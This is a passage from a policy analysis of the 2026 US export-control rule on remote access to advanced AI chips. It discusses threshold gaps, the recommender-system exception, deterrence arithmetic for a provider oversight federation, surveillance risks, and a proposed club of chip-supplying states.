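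Several companies in the chain must check customers. A chip seller must get information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers are also expected to keep these records. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

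The operator is responsible too. If it installs chips legally and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence even though the chips haven't moved. The rule also applies when a customer outside the restricted countries trains a model for a company inside them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore advises operators that they may need to change their contracts to learn about their customers' customers. Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then isn't enough.

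Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. Suppliers using that exception must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, products, quantities and processing performance, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

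### Does capacity from unconnected providers count together?

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting 800 H100s for the same Chinese customer evenly between two linked data centers.

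Two unconnected clouds don't operate as a unified whole, so on the most natural reading their capacity does not count together. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Each provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the customer has 7,000 chips and more than nine times the threshold in total. The definition has no provision for adding these figures together. BIS has not addressed this case directly, and a later clarification could change the answer.

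The answer may already be different if the customer links the chips together. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the rule covers digital as well as physical links. A customer that trains one model across two clouds, using its own software to move data between them, might therefore link them in the legal sense. But the licence requirement applies only once the providers know this is happening, and neither can see the other's half of the job. A customer that runs ten separate jobs would be at less legal risk, and could still answer users' requests or train ten smaller models.

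It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the chips that different customers rent at one site. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, their 1,000 chips exceed the threshold only if the operator has to count them together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this unresolved, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) names the threshold and how chips are added up as issues that companies should raise in their comments.

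The new rule thus leaves open much of the gap that joint oversight is meant to close, and may discourage providers from closing it. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely. If another member warns a provider that its customer secretly has a Chinese parent, the provider can no longer say it didn't know, and may need a licence to keep serving that customer. Honest providers should welcome the warning, but one that earns a lot from such a customer might prefer not to receive it, so the federation should send warnings automatically, not only on request.

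### Can the rule last, and does it reach enough?

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and then issued the rule anyway. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule. BIS also now says that an older rule has forbidden some of these rentals since 2023, which could worry providers that relied on its earlier advice.

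The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) notes that a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though it expects the US government to address this. It estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. In its model, if the rule stopped another 10 percentage points of those rentals, China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. These estimates are rough, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the government will enforce the rule.

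An exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, could be another weakness. One company runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, where most of the rented compute that ChinaTalk tracked is. It earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, which created TikTok. BIS requires companies that use the exception to file a report, but a claim that chips only rank videos is hard to check from outside. The workload classifiers described earlier can distinguish training from inference, but they might not distinguish a recommender from a chatbot answering users.

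The rule's purpose limits its value for joint oversight more than its gaps do. It requires providers to ask where a customer's parent company is based. An American company that wanted to train a model for cyberattacks would pass that check, while a harmless Chinese university spin-off might not. Providers will still have better ownership records, which are among the most expensive things for a federation to collect.

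Other recent AI laws mainly bind developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations in training. The developer supplies the operation count itself. Compute providers' invoices would be a useful check on that count, but none of these laws sets up a regular comparison.

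### Would a legal duty help or harm?

The experience of nuclear operators and DNA sellers suggests that a voluntary scheme works better with a government behind it. The ten-provider example shows how a law and a federation could strengthen each other. A provider that quietly stops monitoring gains $2 million a year, so a fine deters it if

**chance of being caught × fine > $2 million**

If a regulator working alone would catch one cheat in twenty each year, the fine has to exceed $40 million to deter cheating. A fine that large could bankrupt a small cloud provider, so it might never be imposed. If audits and warnings within the federation raise the chance of being caught to one in two, a fine of just over $4 million is enough.

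Threatening to regulate is easier than passing a law, but less reliable. Companies may do only enough to make the threat go away. Critics suspected chemical companies of this under Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety program. The threat must also be believable, which is harder now that the 2024 draft rule on customer checks has stalled.

Opponents of a legal duty warn that customers will move abroad. Some early evidence comes from the November rule. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that this would be risky and that large enough clusters would be hard to find. DeepSeek has also been training its next model on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Customers who leave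 may therefore become harder to monitor.

But this rule applies to American chips in almost every foreign country, so moving from Malaysia to another country would not avoid it. An ordinary national law on cloud companies would be much easier to escape. The objection is therefore weaker against a duty that applies wherever the chips go than against one that a country imposes only on its own providers.

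Small providers have a better complaint. They need the same lawyers and procedures as a hyperscaler but have fewer customers to pay for them, and they can lose money before anyone has accused them of anything. According to the same Hindustan Times report, bankers were reassessing a plan to finance chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that would rent them to ByteDance. Similar pressure from lenders could also support a federation's suspensions. But Aolani is an awkward example of an innocent small company, because its business plan was to serve a restricted customer. A fairer test will be whether small clouds with no such customers also have trouble getting chips and loans.

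Once providers keep good records of who uses computing power, a government can request them for other purposes, so the system could enable surveillance even if no one misuses it at first. In the United States, the government can often obtain a customer's name, payment details and times of use with a subpoena that no judge has approved. A future administration could search these records for political opponents or for companies from a country it dislikes.

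Privacy-preserving calculations reduce this risk because no office holds all the records, but each provider still has its own and could receive a subpoena for them. Short retention periods would help more, because a provider that deletes detailed records after a year can't hand over five years of them. It may also be unable to help an investigation that starts late.

A limited law seems the best compromise. It would require large providers to record their biggest customers in a standard form, protect a defined exchange of those records, and punish false entries. The providers would still run the exchange themselves, without central management. A minimum of around 1,000 chips per customer would limit most small clouds' paperwork to a few cases a year. A ban on using the joint totals for unrelated purposes would answer part of the surveillance objection, but its strength would depend on how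 well courts enforced it.

### How a club of states could use chips

One country's law covers its own companies, but most of the best AI chips depend on a few countries. American companies design them, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. These countries could form a club that supplies chips without restriction only to data centres under agreed oversight.

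Member countries would agree on what providers must do, such as identify their large customers, keep standard records and take part in a comparison with other providers. Each government would check the providers on its territory. Data centres that passed could buy chips without a separate licence for each shipment, while others would have to apply and wait. A country that stopped checking would lose this easier access to chips until it started again.

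Faster delivery could be a large club benefit. Rented at $2 an hour each, 10,000 chips earn about $480,000 a day, so a provider that waited two months for a licence would lose almost $29 million in rental income. Even after subtracting electricity and other costs, this is probably more than the $2 million a provider saves by free-riding in the ten-provider example. The benefit grows with the number of chips a provider wants to buy, so the fastest-growing providers would have the most reason to comply.

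American rules have included parts of such a club. In 2024 BIS created a programme that let approved foreign data centres get chips more quickly. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners to which companies could send chips without a licence. Approved global providers would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and report to BIS.

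The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches such conditions even to sales to China. Its January 2026 rule requires buyers of certain chips to run strict customer checks, and applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Under the November rule, a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system.

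None of these rules admits countries based on the quality of their oversight. Washington chose the 18 partners in the Diffusion Rule mainly because it trusted them, and Malaysia could not have joined by checking its customers better than France did. A group that admitted countries for their oversight would need published criteria and a way for applicants to prove they met them. That would give countries such as Malaysia and Brazil a reason to improve their oversight, but it would also force Washington to accept some countries it has political reasons to exclude.

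The club could also bring the providers' arrangement close to central management. If a provider automatically loses access to chips for withholding a figure from the federation, the export authority is in effect compelling it to answer. Governments could avoid this by checking only that a provider keeps accurate records and takes part, and leaving members to deal with individual customers.

The US government would also have to convince other governments that its terms will last. BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026 in the same document that created the remote-access rule. A government that has to pass a law and train inspectors before its data centres qualify may wait to see whether the next set of conditions lasts longer.
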